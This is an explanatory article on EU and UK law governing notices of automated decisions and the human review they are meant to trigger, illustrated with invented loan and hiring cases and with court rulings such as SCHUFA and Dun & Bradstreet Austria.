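# Notices of Algorithmic Decisions and the Human Review They Are Meant to Trigger

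## How a notice is meant to lead to a human review

An organisation sends a notice of an algorithmic decision to tell a person that a computer system has decided, or helped to decide, something important about them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives two typical cases, a scoring model that refuses a loan within minutes and fraud software that shuts down a driver's account. Many laws require such notices. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the recipient can usually ask for a human to review the decision.

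These rights mostly apply to decisions that are both solely automated and significant. A decision is solely automated if no person played a meaningful part in it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, such as the loss of credit, work or benefits. The main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018 and has a British version, the UK GDPR.

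An organisation can offer a human review in every refusal notice and still provide only token reviews (rubber-stamping), in which a clerk confirms every refusal that is challenged. In a substantive review, someone considers the case and has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. Whether telling people about human review leads to substantive reviews is an empirical question that no statute settles by itself.

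### One refused loan

Nadia, an invented applicant, asks an online bank in Britain for £8,000 to replace her work van. The bank's model reads her application, her account history and a file from a credit reference agency, and produces an algorithmic output, in this case a 14 per cent chance that she will default. The agency's file lists a phone debt as unpaid, though she settled it two years ago. The model has therefore used a false record, even though it worked exactly as its designers intended. Nadia is probably the only person involved who could spot the error, which is the best practical argument for telling her anything.

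A threshold turns the score into a decision. The bank refuses everyone above 10 per cent, and no employee looks at the application before the refusal goes out. The main risk at this step is that the bank thinks of the score as advice, or of the refusal as a product setting, and so never starts on the duties that follow.

The lender then emails Nadia the notice. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) in March 2026. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ICO, 2026) uses a loan as its example. The applicant might need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The lender must also explain how the applicant can challenge the decision and reach a human. Nadia can look for the receipt if the email mentions a phone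 debt, but she has nothing to answer if it refers only to "our lending criteria". If the email lands in her spam folder and she never sees it, it can't lead to a review.

Nadia now has to make a request. She may decide that arguing with a bank is hopeless, borrow at a worse rate elsewhere, or assume the decision was based on something she doesn't know. If she does write, her message goes into a queue. Under the UK rules the bank has one month to act, and can take two more if the request is complex or she has made several. The van may be gone by then. A customer service team may also answer her with a template, so that her request never reaches anyone who could reopen the file.

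If a case reaches a reviewer, the ICO expects the reviewer to have all the data the system used and to consider any new evidence the applicant sends. A reviewer who sees only the score can do little except agree with it. Even a well-informed reviewer may defer to the machine, a tendency known as automation bias. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, points out that a computer's recommendation can seem infallible, and that officials can also reduce their own responsibility by following it.

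The last step is the outcome of the review. If the review works as intended, the reviewer reads the receipt, strikes out the debt and approves the loan. In a worse case, the reviewer agrees with Nadia but cannot change the result in the bank's system. In another, the bank approves the loan but nobody corrects the agency's file, and the next lender refuses her for the same reason. The ICO wants organisations to record each review and monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may mean that the system has a fault.

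Losses along such a chain multiply. Some made-up numbers show how fast. Say that 60 per cent of the people whom the bank wrongly refuses read and understand the notice, 20 per cent of those make a request, 80 per cent of the requests reach a reviewer, and the reviewer puts half of those right. Then

0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.048,

and the bank corrects fewer than five wrong refusals in a hundred. A perfect reviewer would raise that only to about ten. Meanwhile the bank reverses 40 per cent of the wrong refusals that customers contest, which looks like a healthy appeals process. Figures on contested cases give no information about the people who never wrote in.

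### Two routes to a human

Nadia's route depends on her receiving the notice, understanding it and asking for a review. In the other route, the system passes the case to a person without a request. Her bank could, for instance, send an underwriter every application that scores between 8 and 12 per cent, or every one in which two sources of data conflict.

The European Commission considered human review of loan decisions in its 1992 commentary on a draft privacy directive, quoted in *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000). Lenders would have been allowed to approve a loan based on a score alone. If the score was negative, they would have had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by delaying their final answer until they had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. Under that plan, a person would have reviewed Nadia's application before the refusal, without her having to ask.

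Organisations also flag cases for their own purposes. In risk selection, an algorithm picks out cases for a human to examine. Tax offices use it to look for fraud, and the people selected may never find out why an inspector is looking at them. According to Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, the German Tax Code keeps the workings of such a system secret because anyone who understood them could get round it. He suggests that independent oversight may protect people better than explanations in such cases. But secrecy also disadvantages the people flagged. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), heard evidence of AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and concluded that people often do not know that AI is affecting them. A human does examine these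 people's cases, but starts out knowing that the algorithm has marked them as suspect.

People who don't request a review get one only if the system flags their case, and it doesn't flag cases in which it is confidently wrong. Nadia's is one of these. At 14 per cent she falls outside the band that would go to an underwriter, and nothing in the data conflicts with the false debt, so a bank that relies on flags alone would never review her case.

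Applicants have a legal right to a review that they themselves request, and random checks do not satisfy it. If the bank audited one refusal in fifty, the ICO would not accept the audits as that review.

### Four ways of finding out

Nadia might learn about the algorithm at several points, and what she learns depends a good deal on when. An advance notice comes before any decision. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) describes an online retailer that decides automatically whether to offer credit. At sign-up, the retailer tells customers that it will analyse their past behaviour and transactions and run a soft credit check, and it links to more detail. It adds short messages later as they shop. This notice is useful to someone who wants to shop elsewhere, but it cannot mention the phone debt because it comes before any refusal.

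A decision notice comes with or after the decision and explains the reasons for that decision, its effect and how to challenge it. The ICO insists that repeating the privacy notice is not enough.

She can also demand an explanation. Under the right of access, a person may ask an organisation for the data it holds on them, and the answer must cover any automated decision-making and the logic involved. Rijo writes that most people discover an automated decision this way. He offers no figures, but if he is right, the scheme has a problem, because a person who has to ask whether a decision exists has evidently not had a notice that worked.

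Public registers describe systems but not the individuals they affect. Since 2024, British central government departments have had to publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (ICO, 2026) reports that by November 2025 the register listed more than 100 systems, including tools for scoring risk in Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit, and for enforcing child maintenance. Such a list is very useful to a journalist or a welfare adviser, but a claimant cannot tell from it whether one of the tools was used on their own claim. Of the four, only the decision notice reaches people without their asking when they have something specific to contest.

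### Involvement before, intervention after

Much of the confusion in this field comes from two similar phrases, "human involvement" and "human intervention". Human involvement is the part a person plays before a decision takes effect. Human intervention is a person's re-examination of an automated decision at the affected individual's request. The ICO warns organisations not to confuse the two, because they have opposite legal consequences.

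The ICO, in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), illustrates the difference between human involvement and human intervention with two examples. In the first, an employer's clocking-in system flags that a worker has been late a certain number of times, and the HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. This is involvement, and the decision is not solely automated because the manager makes it. In the second, a bank's profiling system decides in real time whether to raise a customer's credit limit, and no one looks at the case unless the customer challenges the result. That later review is intervention, and the original decision still counts as solely automated.

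Human involvement in making a decision therefore takes it outside the rules on automated decisions, while human intervention afterwards is a safeguard within those rules. Suppose Nadia's bank has an underwriter review her credit score before refusing her application. If the underwriter really weighs each application, she has no statutory right to ask for another human review. If the underwriter just clicks "confirm", the decision still counts in law as solely automated, and she keeps that right. But a bank that believes its underwriter's review is meaningful will not tell her about the right, so she may receive neither the notice nor the review.

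It is hard to say how often this happens, and the ICO's own evidence conflicts. Its impact assessment notes that many organisations class their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because people remain involved. Government survey figures in the same document seem to support this, with 84 per cent of organisations using AI saying that they check its outputs and only 2 per cent reporting no oversight. But Chambers, a legal publisher, reported that when the ICO spoke with 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, it found that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. The recruitment finding deserves more weight than the survey, despite the small sample, because an organisation that misjudges its own process will also misreport it in a questionnaire.

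In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against the ride-hailing company Uber, in a case where both human involvement and notice had failed. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that between 2018 and 2022 software suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud or for low customer ratings, and permanently shut out those whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber told drivers too little about the automation. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). A review on appeal would not have met her objection. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator through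 a human rights group. Uber has stopped the practices and has appealed against the fine.

### From France in 1978 to the GDPR

The rule is older than the technology it now governs. In the 1970s, a news report revealed that the French government planned to link its files on each citizen through a single identifier, in a database called SAFARI, and the scandal led to a data protection law. According to Djeffal, the clause on automated decisions in a 1976 bill covered only courts and public administration, and parliament extended it to private bodies. Members had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", though such systems were still largely hypothetical in France.

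*Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* barred judges from basing any decision that appraised a person's conduct on an automated profile, even in part. Government and private decisions that appraised conduct could use a profile, but not as their sole basis. The Act also gave people a right to know and dispute the data and logic used against them, but it did not give them a right to a human reviewer.

The EU took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. The Commission said it feared that institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" and leave them no say. It also wrote in 1992 that a machine's result looks so objective that the official in charge may give it too much weight. Article 15 allowed automated decisions under certain conditions, and its example of a safeguard was letting the person put their point of view. Bygrave argued that someone responsible for the decision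 then had to take that view into account. But as he read the text, a person who objected could make the organisation re-examine the criteria behind the decision but could not make it change them. He compared the right to a house of cards because so many conditions had to hold before it applied.

The Commission's 2012 draft of the GDPR mentions "human intervention", again only as an example. The European Parliament's 2014 version would also have covered decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing, and would have required a human assessment with an explanation of the result. Article 22 of the final regulation includes neither provision. It restricts significant decisions that are solely automated, but permits them where a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In cases of contract or consent, the organisation must offer at least human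 intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to contest the decision.

Britain has since loosened the restriction. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The ICO's guidance on the new articles is still a draft, and the final version is due in winter 2026, according to the schedule in the ICO's *Technology*. A lender like Nadia's no longer has to fit within an exception before its software refuses her, so her protection now depends mainly on what the bank tells her afterwards and what happens when she replies.

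## Deciding whether a process counts as an automated decision

Nadia's bank owes her the notice and the review only if its refusal is both solely automated and significant. Someone at the bank has to work that out, probably long before she applies and from a diagram of the process. The test is the same in EU and British law. The rules on automated decisions apply if there is a decision about a person, it has a legal or similarly significant effect on that person, and no human played a meaningful part before it took effect.

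The answers are easy in Nadia's case, but they get harder when software only scores people, or sorts them for someone else to decide on. An organisation that gives one answer for its whole system can therefore be wrong about some people.

### Is there a decision, and is it significant?

The GDPR does not define "decision". The ICO takes it to mean a conclusion that follows some analysis and may influence what happens to a person or engage their rights. A shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, so a till that rejects a card is just applying a human's rule. But a lettings platform makes a decision if its software assesses someone's rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks the lease. The 14 per cent is likewise an evaluation of Nadia that no manager made, even though her bank might argue that the software merely applies the 10 per cent threshold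 its managers set.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal status or rights, as a visa refusal or a fine does. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define. The ICO tells organisations to consider the effect on a person's money, work, health, education, housing, reputation and choices. Automatically refusing an online credit application counts, while recommending a film usually doesn't. An automatic freeze on a bank account can count, and a game that profiles children to keep them playing probably can too. The same decision may have little effect on one person but seriously harm another. In the ICO's view, an organisation that can't reliably tell which people would be seriously affected should give everyone the safeguards.

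These questions are hard to answer for risk selection. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, produced risk reports on people who might deserve investigation. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court that heard a challenge to SyRI agreed that submitting a risk report had a significant effect on people, though not a legal one. The court declined to say whether the reports met the GDPR's definition of an automated decision. Instead, it counted their effect against the system under the human right to private life.

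### Was a human meaningfully involved?

Most disputes are about the third question. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" but doesn't define "solely". European regulators issued guidance on the term in 2018. *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) quotes and criticises that guidance, which requires authority, competence and attention to all the relevant data, much the same qualities as a substantive review.

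Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 inserted, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person from their data. The ICO is cautious about profiling because reviewers can find a complex profile difficult to explain or challenge.

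Under the ICO's draft guidance, a human should be involved in every case, while the outcome can still change. Spot checks are not acceptable, either here or for reviews on request. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement.

British and EU rules differ most in the consequences of classifying a process as an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An EU lender that wrongly thinks a human is involved may therefore be making prohibited decisions. A British lender that makes the same mistake has usually only failed to provide the required safeguards, unless it used sensitive data.

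British ministers can also change the test. With Parliament's approval, the Secretary of State may declare whether a type of case has meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect. A government could use this power to exempt a whole class of decisions from the rules without passing a new Act. Article 22 gives nobody such a power, although the European Commission has proposed rewriting the article.

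The British Act has different rules for the police and the intelligence services. A police force can withhold the safeguards, including the notice, if they would prejudice an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as it reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement, even if the suspect hasn't asked for a review. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If an officer had that opportunity every day and never used it, the decisions would not count as entirely automated under this test, but they would count as automated under the one that applies to Nadia's bank.

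### When the score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and to erase entries that she said were wrong. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal the factors or their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

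The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The judges concluded that a credit agency takes an automated decision by producing a score if a lender "draws strongly" on it. They read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the lender had made a decision, as SCHUFA argued, nobody could have given OQ a proper explanation, because the lender did not know how the score worked and the agency, which did, had not decided anything. The judges thought that this would leave a gap in the law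 and encourage organisations to get round it.

A loan officer at the bank can't take the score out of Article 22 by signing the refusal, because the automated decision has already happened elsewhere. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) reads the judgment as applying even if the officer does more than rubber-stamp the score and has real power to decide otherwise. An underwriter might spend twenty minutes on each file and still follow the score 97 times out of 100. Her involvement might well be meaningful under the British test, which depends on what she does, but the score might still have decided the matter under the European test, which depends on the weight it carried. On this reading of the judgment, it makes no difference whether she agrees so often because she defers to the score or because the score is good.

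The ruling's reach is uncertain. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders behave. They set no percentage at which a lender begins to draw "strongly" on a score, so an agency whose clients give its scores less weight could argue that the ruling doesn't cover it. The case also involved three parties, whereas an employer that scores its own applicants controls both the method and the decision. Those applicants would not face OQ's problem of being unable to get an explanation from anyone, though the worry about evasion would still arise. British courts do not have to follow the judgment, because it came after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

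Applicants have a right to human intervention from the organisation responsible for the automated decision, which for the score is the agency. A reviewer there could delete a false debt like Nadia's but could not grant the loan, so an applicant in her position might need one review to correct the score and another to get the lender to reconsider.

### Filters that run before the human

Credit scoring is one example of a wider problem that Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, call multi-stage profiling, in which a series of automated and human steps leads to an outcome. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software passes 200 applications to a recruiter, who reads them all carefully and rejects 150. The employer can truthfully say that a human chose everyone on its shortlist. But software alone rejected 800 of the 950 people turned down at this stage, and the recruiter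 could not have shortlisted any good candidates among them because she never saw their applications.

Binns and Veale found five complications of this kind. A process may have adequate human input overall but none for some of the people in it. An early automated step may rule out some outcomes before a human is involved. It is also unclear whether a step's potential effect can make it significant, or only its actual effect. If the potential effect counts, all 1,000 applicants faced a significant decision at the filter, but if only the actual effect counts, just the 800 did, and the employer could not have known in advance whom to tell. Following the ICO's advice to protect everyone when in doubt would at least solve the employer's problem of knowing whom to tell.

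The other two complications concern which step in the chain counts as the decision, and how focusing on the last step can hide the importance of earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for the online law journal Jotwell in 2022, gave the example of software that estimates how much a person is willing to pay. A human may use the estimate when deciding on insurance or housing, and because the human decides last, Article 22 does not apply to the estimate. Binns and Veale themselves doubted that courts or regulators could find an interpretation that was clear, fair and consistent for many realistic cases.

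Six months before the SCHUFA judgment, Davis and Schwemer proposed treating each automated step as a possible decision in its own right and asking how strongly it affects the person. Although the rule would then reach processes that involve a human, they argue that the word "solely" would still matter, because the rule would cover only the earlier, fully automated decision and not the human's. The Court of Justice took much the same approach to credit scores.

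The reply works well for a filter, where the 800 got an automated decision and the 200 got a human one, but it is less convincing for a ranking. Suppose the software excludes nobody but ranks one applicant 940th, and the recruiter gets tired and stops at 200. A more patient recruiter would have read the same list to the end. Whether the ranking decided anything therefore depends on the recruiter's habits, which can be learned only by observing them.

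### What the ICO saw in recruitment

In talks with more than 30 employers about recruitment, the ICO looked, though not very closely, at whether their hiring processes counted as automated decisions. The employers had all volunteered, according to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026). Many automated hiring tools give each candidate a "fit" score based on written answers or skills tests, using weights the recruiter sets for qualities such as adaptability.

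Most of the employers said they used the tools for decision support. According to the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, they generally required hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and manually select the candidates who would go through. They argued that this made the decisions human, but they could not consistently show what stopped a manager with many applications from relying too heavily on the scores. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, so it judged many of the decisions to be solely automated.

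One ICO case study describes a tool that rates each candidate red, amber or green and also lets the manager read the candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review every candidate's answers but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject each candidate.

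The ICO says this was neither an audit nor an investigation, and describes its findings with words like "many" and "frequently" instead of counts, so they don't give a rate for British employers. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than average, so the problem may well be worse elsewhere. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc has a commercial interest in the subject, but respondents had no obvious reason to exaggerate this.

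### One process, two candidates

Two hypothetical applicants, Priya and Tom, apply for the same job through a tool like the one in the case study. The tool labels Priya green and Tom red. The manager opens Priya's answers, compares them with her CV, decides she has too little experience and rejects her. The manager then sees Tom's red label and rejects him in two seconds. Both get the same email thanking them and saying the company considered their application carefully.

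The first two questions have the same answers for Priya and Tom, because each rejection follows an evaluation of the candidate and losing the chance of a job is significant. The answer to the third question differs. The manager had the same authority, training and access to information in both cases but gave real thought only to Priya's, so her rejection was a human decision and Tom's was a solely automated one.

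Tom is therefore entitled to a notice and can ask for a human review. Priya has neither right under the automated decision rules. An amber candidate could be in either position, and the employer cannot tell which unless it keeps a record of the applications the manager read.

The ICO says employers can either make sure that someone properly considers every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. In its example of the first option, a recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, with the CVs to hand, before making each decision. Combining the two, with careful reading for candidates rated green and safeguards for those rated red, would probably not satisfy the ICO, which wants human involvement to be consistent for everyone within a hiring stage.

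If managers at an EU employer nearly always followed the colour ratings, Priya too could argue from the SCHUFA judgment that her rating was itself the decision, however long the manager spent on her CV. Her case would be weak evidence that managers followed the ratings, since the manager went against a green one.

### The reward for claiming a human

An employer saves itself a lot of work by classing Tom's rejection as a human decision. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people that automated decision-making exists, how it works and what it may lead to, at least for decisions within Article 22. For other decisions, they can often say less. The employer also avoids having to set up a way to challenge the result and find reviewers to run it. A wrong classification is unlikely to be caught, because Tom doesn't know that software marked him red and so has no reason to complain. *Automation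 Bias in the AI Act* calls it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human made a decision, and proving that no human did can't be much easier.

The result is backwards. Priya got no notice, but someone read her application. If an employer openly rejects an applicant by software, that applicant gets a notice and can ask for a human review. Tom got only a token review, but the employer counted it as real, so he is the least likely of the three to find out what happened.

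Official estimates of how common automated decision-making is seem to depend heavily on how it is defined. The ICO's impact assessment cites a 2024 Bank of England survey in which three quarters of British financial firms reported using AI. About 55 per cent of their AI applications involved automated decision-making, but the firms described only 2 per cent of those as fully autonomous. In a government survey from the same year, only 1 per cent of businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making, compared with 10 per cent of large firms. These estimates are too far apart to be much help in working out how many people are owed a notice.

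Employers can make this mistake in good faith. Those in the ICO's study seem to have believed what they said, and a company that has paid for a dashboard and trained its managers to use it will naturally think the managers make the decisions. But because the mistake saves money, companies tend to take longer to correct it.

Britain's move away from prohibiting automated decisions may weaken employers' incentive to deny making them, because admitting to them is now less burdensome. The ICO gathered its evidence before the new articles took full effect, so it is not known whether British employers now admit to them more often. EU regulators may soon have evidence of their own, because the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

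### Why decision support might deserve lighter duties

There are good reasons not to close the gap by applying the same duties whenever software influences a significant decision. Almost every official and manager now uses software that sorts or searches something. Davis and Schwemer discuss a tool that finds similar past cases for a public employee deciding on a welfare benefit. If the employee reads those cases, disagrees with some and writes a reasoned decision, a notice of automated decision-making would mislead the claimant about who decided. People who got such a notice with every letter would also soon stop reading the notices.

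Imposing the same duties whether or not a person is involved would also remove one reason to involve people. An employer that pays a manager to read applications carefully does so partly to avoid the automated decision rules. If it had to provide the full safeguards anyway, it could leave all the rejections to the software and respond only to candidates who complain. The ICO accepts that human involvement "can work as its own safeguard", provided that every candidate gets it.

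LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government innovation office and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that many decisions outside Article 22 still carry duties of transparency and human review, under wider data protection law or the rules for public bodies. An organisation must still have a legal basis for using people's data and must tell them how it uses the data. These duties are weaker than those under Article 22. A general privacy notice might tell Tom that the employer uses software in recruitment without telling him that it had rejected him.

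The argument for lighter duties is sound for Priya and the welfare claimant, because both got the human consideration that the safeguards exist to provide. It does not hold for Tom, and employers most often make it about processes that include people like him. A reasonable compromise is to keep the exemption but make the organisation prove in each case that it applies. Under the ICO's draft guidance, organisations would record how the human was involved, which is a step towards this. The manager's note about Priya's experience would be enough proof, but for Tom the employer could show only a red label and the time of a click.

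## What notices must say in the European Union and the United Kingdom

If Nadia's bank accepts that its refusal was both solely automated and significant, it has to tell her so. What it must tell her depends on whether she lives in the UK or the EU. A British lender must give her information about her own refusal and explain how she can reach a human. An EU lender must let a human review the refusal if she asks, but no article of the GDPR plainly obliges it to mention that option in the refusal email. Newer EU laws set stricter rules for some groups, mainly users of online platforms and people who find work through apps.

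### The GDPR's duties to inform

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR use nearly identical wording about automated decisions and differ mainly in timing. Under Article 13, an organisation that collects data from a person must inform them when it collects the data. Under Article 14, an organisation that gets the data from another source, such as a credit agency, must inform the person within a month, or earlier if it contacts them or passes the data on before then. Under Article 15, the person has to ask for the information, and the organisation normally has a month to answer.

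The key phrase in all three, which Rijo quotes, is "meaningful information about the logic involved". If Nadia lived in Utrecht, her lender could try to meet Article 13 with a general paragraph on the application form about how it scores applicants. To learn about the phone debt, she would have to make an access request under Article 15.

The right to human intervention in Article 22(3) would cover most automated loan decisions, because they rest on a contract or consent. If a decision rests on a law, as many tax and welfare decisions do, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list human intervention as one of them. A benefit claimant may therefore have a weaker claim to a human reviewer under the GDPR than a loan applicant.

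Article 13 also lists the rights that an organisation must tell people about, including access, correction, erasure and objection, but not human intervention. A regulator could still infer a duty to mention it, because organisations must make it easy for people to use their rights, and people can't easily use a right they don't know about. But an EU lender has more room than a British one to avoid mentioning human review.

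The GDPR was also unclear about how much an explanation had to cover. Its preamble mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but its articles refer only to "the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether a person could demand reasons for their own result or only a description of the system. In February 2025, in a case about a phone contract, the Court of Justice largely settled the question.

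### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The customer, known as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator turned her down because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had assessed her finances automatically and rated them too weak. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic to her. The agency went to court, citing trade secrecy, and in 2019 the court found that the agency had broken Article 15. CK asked the Vienna city authorities to enforce that ruling. They refused, saying the agency had already done enough, although it had told her nothing further. She appealed to a Viennese court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

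The judges held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of how the system worked and of the result it produced for them. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, clearly enough for the person to see which data it used and how. Sending a complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step the algorithm takes, since hardly anyone could follow it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

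This suggestion, usually called a counterfactual explanation, is practical but leaves the company a lot of choice. Nadia's score was 14 per cent and the bank's limit was 10. Suppose she would have scored 8 without the false phone debt, or 9.5 if she had asked for £5,000 instead of £8,000. The bank could truthfully give her either explanation. If it mentioned the debt, she would look for the receipt, but if it mentioned only the loan size, she would leave with a smaller loan and the false debt still on her file. A company that chooses the second explanation may not mean to hide anything, because the loan size is the more natural change to suggest.

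Under the judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much to disclose. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would endanger a business secret, but the judges ruled that a country cannot decide the balance in advance. If this rule had been in place when SCHUFA refused to tell OQ how it weighted her data, the agency would have had to justify its secrecy to the authority or the court.

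The ruling makes explanations much more useful, but it doesn't make them arrive sooner. Under Article 15, people still have to request an explanation, and CK had waited more than five years since her first court victory. Later cases may go faster. Rijo reports that on 28 May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

### What the Dutch regulator would accept

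The judgment left the practical details to national authorities. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published draft guidelines on 21 April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, describes two kinds of explanation. The first is a general explanation, which the organisation gives unprompted, usually before the decision, for instance when someone fills in an application form. It covers the categories of data that the system may use and how much weight each factor carries overall.

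The specific explanation covers the decision about one person. It includes the personal data used as factors, their weights in that decision, and any intermediate results, such as a score or a risk category. The organisation provides it on request, which means the AP accepts that people should normally have to ask before learning what counted against them. This is a fair reading of the GDPR, though it is inconvenient for Nadia.

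The AP recommends presenting the explanation in layers. The first would tell the person that the decision was automated, what was decided, what follows from it, which data mattered most and what rights they have. The second would give the details of the person's own case. If lenders followed this advice, they would at least tell their customers about the right to human intervention.

In the draft, the AP also tells organisations to avoid "may", "could" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court has ruled too unclear for such an explanation. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reproduces the draft's example of a bad notice, which tells an applicant that he scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The AP's improved version states that the lender rejected the application and that the amount requested had the most impact. This version is easy to understand, but if Nadia received only that, she would still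 not know about the debt.

Whether an organisation can explain a decision at all depends on the model. The AP's example of an easy one is a formula for house prices in Groningen:

price = 100,000 + 5,000 × floor area in square metres.

Each extra square metre adds €5,000, so a seller can check the result by hand. For a model with hundreds of interacting factors, an organisation can calculate counterfactuals or use software such as SHAP or LIME, which estimates how much each factor contributed to one result. The AP cites a study that compared such techniques with the GDPR's requirements and found that none yet explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it, so organisations may have to add context. The AP sees no adequate technique for the most opaque models, and it expects organisations to work out whether they can explain a system before they use it on anyone.

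A chatbot's answer to why it decided something doesn't count either. If a language model answers that the square root of 9 is 3 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, it has justified the answer without describing how it got there. A bank that used a language model to refuse loans could easily make this mistake, because the model would write Nadia a plausible letter about her finances whether or not the reasons in it had affected the decision.

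A good explanation can reveal problems other than wrong entries in a file. The draft describes how an automated system rejected a Finnish man's loan application. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. A reviewer who only reran his figures would have found nothing wrong with them.

Organisations may limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system, but Hogan Lovells notes that a general concern is not enough. The organisation must name the specific risk, explain as much as it can, and tell the person that it has withheld information and why. According to PPC Land, it must also tell them that they can complain to the AP or go to court. The AP took comments on the draft until 26 May 2026 and planned to revise it before publishing a final version.

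### Information with the decision in Britain

British law still has the general duties of Articles 13 to 15, but Article 22C of the UK GDPR adds a separate duty to inform people about the decision itself. An organisation that takes a significant, solely automated decision about someone must have measures in place that do four things:

- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations, meaning put their side of the story
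- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest the decision.

The ICO's draft guidance treats the first of these as necessary for using the others. The ICO expects the organisation to explain which factors contributed, whether profiling was involved and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. The last item might be the most valuable to Nadia, because even a single line naming the credit reference agency would tell her where to look for the mistake. The ICO adds that unclear explanations take up the organisation's time, because people then ask for reviews they don't need.

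In ICO guidance, "must" generally marks a legal requirement and "should" marks what the regulator expects unless there is a good reason to do otherwise. Under the draft, a lender must explain how to challenge a decision, but it only "should" do so when it gives the decision. The draft also uses "should" for listing the factors, profiling and outside data. A lender could argue that sending a link a week later, or giving less detailed reasons, still complies with Article 22C. But it would probably struggle to persuade the regulator, because the draft rules out merely repeating a privacy notice.

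The ICO recognises that people will often make representations, ask for human intervention and contest a decision all at once. If Nadia replies to the bank's refusal with "This is wrong, I paid that debt, please look again", she has done all three. The bank's one-month limit runs from the day it receives her message. If it needs the two extra months, it must tell her within the first month and explain why.

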